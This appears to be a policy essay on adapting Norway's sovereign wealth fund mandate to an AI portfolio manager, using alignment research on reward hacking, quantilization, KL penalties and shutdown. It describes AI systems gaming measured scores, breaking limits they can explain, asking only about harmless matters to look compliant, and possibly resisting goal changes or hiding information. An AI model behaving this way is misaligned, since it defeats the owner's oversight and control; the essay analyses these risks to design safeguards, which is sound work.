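Economists call a contract complete if it sets the agent's reward for every action in every situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that nobody can normally write a complete contract for a person or a complete goal for an AI system, for much the same reasons. Drafters can't foresee every situation, extra clauses take time and money to write, and a court can't enforce a term when it can't establish the facts. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later.

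Their main example is someone paid to carry boxes across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the person walks around it, even though the contract doesn't cover vases. They expect that if they broke it, they would have to pay for the damage, lose future work or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over.

The oil ban in the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's mandate has a similar gap, because it covers oil producers' shares, equivalent securities and depositary receipts (certificates that represent shares) but does not mention derivatives. A swap that paid the fund the return on those shares would earn the same profits without breaking the wording of the ban. Another clause allows derivatives only when they are naturally linked to the fund's investments, so a checker could object, but would have to argue about what "naturally" means. A human manager would probably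 never suggest the swap, knowing it would look bad in the press.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will have to predict which actions a community would condemn and count that against taking them. They wrote before today's language models, which can often recognise that such a swap defeats the purpose of a ban. But trading experiments have shown that a model can explain a limit correctly and then break it. Outside penalties, such as fines or exclusion from a profession, are also hard to apply to software.

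A mandate can name an official to decide questions that its text doesn't settle. Under one proposal, the manager keeps the asset at its index weight and asks the official, who publishes the answer. The ministry shouldn't treat frequent questions as proof of good behaviour because, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out, a system could ask about harmless matters and act without asking where people would object. The official should therefore also examine a random sample of the decisions that the manager did not refer.

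### What each clause assumes

The last column of this table contains proposals, not clauses from an existing mandate.

| Instrument | What it assumes about a human manager | Does this hold for an AI? | Proposed redraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Takes "highest possible return" as a call for sensible effort | Not reliably | Match the index after costs, and try to beat it only with approved strategies |
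| Tracking-error limit | Tries in good faith to stay below it | Unknown until tested | Block orders that would take the forecast over the limit, but allow time to correct breaches the market causes |
| Holdings limits | Seldom searches for unused room | No | Add a limit on the loss in a stated crash |
| Exclusions | Understands and respects their purpose | Partly | Cover derivatives, and forbid new purchases during grace periods |
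| Reporting | Changes the portfolio slowly and can answer for it | No | Limit how fast risk can rise, and keep records from which others can rerun a decision |
| Dismissal | Fears losing a job and a reputation | No | Give named people the power to stop the system, and keep staff who can take over |

The options rule in Norges Bank's 2019 investment mandate shows why limits on holdings need review before they are applied to an AI manager. It let the fund sell options on assets worth up to 2.5 percent of its value, which would now be about NOK 532 billion. Suppose a manager used the whole allowance to insure other investors against falls in share prices of more than 20 percent. The fund would collect a steady income, but a 40 percent fall would cost it about NOK 106 billion. A program that searches for the highest score may use all of such an allowance, even where people might stay well below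 the limit.

The benchmark needs a less demanding objective for a related reason. Economists have found that when an owner strongly rewards what it can measure, people put less effort into what it can't. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of teachers who are paid by test scores and spend less time on creative problem-solving. An AI manager scored only on active return would have no incentive to report honestly or keep markets orderly, so the owner should reward small gains over the index less strongly than it could.

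### The index as a trusted default

Norges Bank Investment Management's *Risk management* calls the cap on tracking error the most important limit on departures from the benchmark. The index is treated as a safe default, and the cap restricts how far the manager may move away from it. AI researchers use defaults in a similar way. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking, a form of specification gaming, as pursuing a measured goal in a way that makes the true result worse than a default policy would have achieved.

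Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a bound called quantilization, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. The designer starts with a range of default actions, such as the trading plans careful people would produce. The system ranks them by expected score and picks one at random from the best fraction, *q*. No plan becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was by default, so the expected amount of any harm is at most 1/*q* times the default amount, even if nobody anticipated it.

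Suppose there are 10,000 plans that people would be equally likely to produce. One of them has the highest score only because of an error in the measure, and would cost the fund NOK 200 billion. The last column assumes that scores are normally distributed.

| The system picks from | Chance of the bad plan | Expected cost, NOK billion | Average score, in standard deviations above the default |
|---|---|---|---|
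| All plans | 1 in 10,000 | 0.02 | 0 |
| The best 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| The best 1% | 1 in 100 | 2 | 2.7 |
| The single best plan | Certain | 200 | 3.9 |

Moving from the best 10 percent to the best 1 percent raises the average score by about half, but multiplies the expected cost by ten.

The guarantee is weaker when the default mixes large gains with large losses, as share trading does. Carey (2019) gives a formula for this case in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*. If a plan can also bring benefits of up to NOK 5 billion that the score doesn't measure, the worst expected cost of picking from the best 10 percent rises from NOK 0.2 billion to 45.2 billion. In that worst case, the plans in the best 10 percent each lose NOK 45.2 billion and all the others each bring NOK 5 billion, so the default still loses almost nothing on average.

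In Carey's tests on three simple games, quantilizers did better than systems that maximised the measured score, but they clearly beat plain imitation of people in only one game.

Quantilizers also do badly when they make repeated choices. If a system picked separately each month from the best 10 percent, a harmful combination of two months' choices could become 100 times as likely as by default. Over twelve months, the factor could reach a trillion. A fund could keep the original tenfold bound only by choosing a whole year's plan at once, which is hardly practical.

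### When a small departure does great harm

Developers of language models more often use a penalty. They train the model to earn a high score and subtract a charge for behaving differently from an earlier version. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = sum of P(x) × ln[P(x) / Q(x)]

Here Q(x) is the default's probability of taking action x, and P(x) is the trained model's.

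Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this penalty can fail when errors in the score are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors become less likely only slowly as their size grows. Suppose the default overvalues an action by an amount *t* with probability 1/*t*², and training raises that probability to 1/*t*. The measured score rises by about 1, but the true result doesn't improve. The last column shows what the divergence would be if the errors were light-tailed, with a default probability of e⁻ᵗ.

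| Size of error, *t* | Default probability | Probability after training | Divergence | Divergence with light tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.036 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0008 | 1.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in a million | 0.00001 | 1.00 |

If the errors have heavy tails, the system can get the same false gain with almost no penalty by choosing rarer and larger errors. Kwa and colleagues don't claim that training will usually find such a strategy, and the two scoring models they tested appeared to have light tails. The penalty works if the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to the true result, but the researchers doubt that the errors are unrelated in practice.

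They add that financial returns are known to be heavy-tailed. Restricting a stock-trading system's score to a fixed range would avoid the problem in the table, but the system would then have no incentive to consider huge losses. A mandate that counted every loss above 2 points as 2 points would have the same flaw.

Unlike divergence, tracking error squares each departure, which helps the owner because a rare event counts more the larger it is. In the example, an error of 100 with a probability of 1 in 100 adds about 100 to the variance of the measured score, and an error of 10,000 with a probability of 1 in 10,000 adds about 10,000. A correct forecast of tracking error would therefore rise where the divergence falls. In practice, the forecast comes from past prices and misses events that those prices don't contain, so the table of clauses includes a limit on the loss in a stated crash.

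An index is also a published list that anyone can check, whereas the default for a language model is usually a prediction of what people would do. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in theory that a divergence limit becomes unreliable for a very capable system when the default is only a prediction of a trusted policy. Current systems are too weak to fail in exactly this way, though an experiment with a language model gave the argument some support. A ministry should therefore avoid replacing the index with a model of how NBIM's staff would have traded. Such a model might also reproduce the staff's bad habits, and according to *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a divergence limit keeps cheating rare only if the default rarely cheats.

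Tracking error doesn't capture conduct that leaves the fund's holdings unchanged, whereas divergence can cover everything a system does, including what it writes. A manager could hold the exact index, with a tracking error of zero, while manipulating closing prices or sending the ministry false reports. The mandate therefore needs rules on conduct as well as a tracking-error limit.

### Limits before trades, and speed between reports

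The words "with the aim that" in the tracking-error clause require a human manager to try to stay within the limit, and a reviewer can judge that effort from meetings and memos. It is much less clear what evidence would show that an AI system had the required aim.

The clause could be split into two rules. The first would block any order, or group of linked orders, that would take forecast tracking error above 1.25 points or raise it further if it was already above that. The second would apply when the market caused the breach, and would give the manager perhaps twelve months to return within the limit. This would keep the present protection against hasty sales without relying on anybody's intentions.

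Quarterly reports are also too slow for a manager that can rebuild a portfolio in days. A proposed speed limit would let trades raise forecast tracking error by at most 0.05 percentage points a week unless a person approved more. Starting from 0.37 points at the end of 2025, trades made without that approval could raise it to at most 1.02 points after 13 weeks. The ministry would therefore see at least one quarterly report before the manager reached the mandate's limit on tracking error.

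Approval thresholds need a similar change. Norges Bank's 2019 rules required the Executive Board to approve any deal in unlisted property above 500 million dollars. A threshold for each deal works when a manager makes a few large decisions, but an AI system could make fifty purchases of 50 million dollars each in a month without needing approval. The threshold should apply to the month's total.

The rules on outside managers assume that different firms make different mistakes. In 2019 no outside manager could run more than 0.5 percent of the fund, or about NOK 106 billion at its present size. If several firms used the same AI model, one flaw could affect all their portfolios at once. Suppose 100 portfolios each contribute a tracking error of 0.04 points:

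| Correlation between the portfolios' active returns | Tracking error of the fund |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 points |
| 0.1 | 1.32 points |
| 1 | 4.00 points |

A correlation of only 0.1 is enough to break Norway's limit. The mandate could therefore cap the total money managed with any one underlying model, whichever firm uses it. The cap may move some money to a worse model, and models from different companies may still share flaws because they learned from similar data.

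### Stopping the system

The threat of dismissal influences people before anyone carries it out. An AI model has no salary or career to lose, and replacing it with another copy would change nothing. The company that supplies the model does have money and a reputation to lose, so the contract should make the supplier pay for some failures. But if the fund fell behind its benchmark by 1.25 percent of its value, the loss would be NOK 266 billion, which few suppliers could cover.

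Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also discuss systems that might resist a change to their goals or hide information from the people who could change them. They call this part of their analysis speculative. Whether or not systems would behave this way, a ministry can require a way to stop the system that doesn't depend on its cooperation. Under one proposal, the Executive Board could order brokers and custodians to reject everything the system sends, and would rehearse this twice a year.

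Stopping new orders leaves the old positions in place. Given the fund's overlap with its index at the end of 2025, returning fully to the index would mean selling roughly NOK 3,300 billion of securities and buying the same amount of others. At NOK 21 billion of sales a day, about 0.1 percent of the fund, this would take more than seven months. The bank would need people who could manage the fund during that time, so it couldn't save all of their salaries by using AI.

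An owner can change an AI manager's instructions without negotiating compensation, which a firm under contract might require. But new instructions can change the system's behaviour, so the bank should repeat its tests before the instructions take effect.

### Advice on the manager's own benchmark

When the ministry asks, the Executive Board must advise it on the investment strategy and on any need to change the mandate. The board may also do so on its own initiative. The bank may comment before the ministry makes significant changes.

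The people who prepare this advice must be independent of those whose results it could affect. That rule protects the owner less well if AI does the work. The bank would meet the requirement even if two employees signed separate documents that the same model had drafted. Calling one copy of the model the adviser and another the manager wouldn't make their errors independent either.

A small change to the index can be worth a lot to a manager. If the adviser recommended an index that was easier to beat by 0.05 percentage points a year, the manager would appear to add NOK 10.6 billion annually without earning the fund anything extra. With a tracking error of 0.37 points, distinguishing an advantage of that size from luck would take about 220 years of results.

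A redrafted clause could require the bank to prepare its advice with a different model from the one that manages money, and to keep information about the manager's score from the advising model. The bank would also publish how the manager would have performed against the proposed index in the past, and judge the manager by the old index for the next five years.

The ministry already gets advice from its Expert Council and from academics. But if these advisers and the ministry's own officials all relied on the manager's model for their analysis, their agreement would be weak evidence that the analysis was right. Each group should state which models it used, and at least one should redo the main calculations without those models.

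### A near-passive mandate or a wide one

If the manager uses the whole tracking-error limit, a one-standard-deviation gap between the fund's return and the benchmark's is about NOK 266 billion a year. A near-passive mandate with a limit of 0.2 percentage points would reduce that gap to about NOK 43 billion.

Cheaper management is a weak reason to accept the larger gap. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Pension Fund 2026* (2026) puts management costs at 0.038 percent of the fund, now about NOK 8 billion a year, which is the most an AI manager could save. The case for a wide mandate has to rest on higher returns. The fund's average lead of 0.12 percentage points over the past 20 years would now be worth about NOK 26 billion a year, and a capable AI manager might do better.

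AI research gives some reason to doubt that an owner can set a limit that allows good departures and stops bad ones. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) explains that a strong penalty for departing from the default holds a system back when the default is mediocre, while a weak one lets it exploit errors in the score. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests, in four small simulated worlds, whether any strength of penalty would rank an honest improvement above both cheating and the safe default. In one world no strength did, while in another some strength did in 40 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the method. These worlds are far simpler than a fund, but a fund's owner also has to choose one limit for many strategies.

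A near-passive mandate would lose less than one might expect. The best statistical evidence of NBIM's skill comes from following the bond index cheaply while exploiting small price differences, and an AI manager could do this under a tight limit on deviations from the index. The fund's property investments, which need a much looser limit, have done badly. A tight limit would rule out large bets that might be correct, such as selling most of the technology companies before a crash, but a parliament that wants such a bet can change the index.

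A wide mandate would also create an unusual conflict of interest. Norges Bank expects companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to list their shares. A manager built on one of their models would then decide how much to invest in the company that made its model and in that company's rivals. Under a near-passive mandate, the index would largely determine these holdings. If a parliament chooses a wide mandate, it should require the manager to hold these companies at their index weights.

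The evidence favours starting near the index. One proposal is an initial limit of 0.2 points, which the ministry could raise for one strategy at a time after the system had passed tests under pressure and an outside firm had checked its results. The limit would return to 0.2 points for each new version of the model until that version passed the same tests. Results alone couldn't justify the increases, because it takes about four years to tell skill from luck even when a strategy has an excellent information ratio of 1, and developers are likely to replace the model before then.
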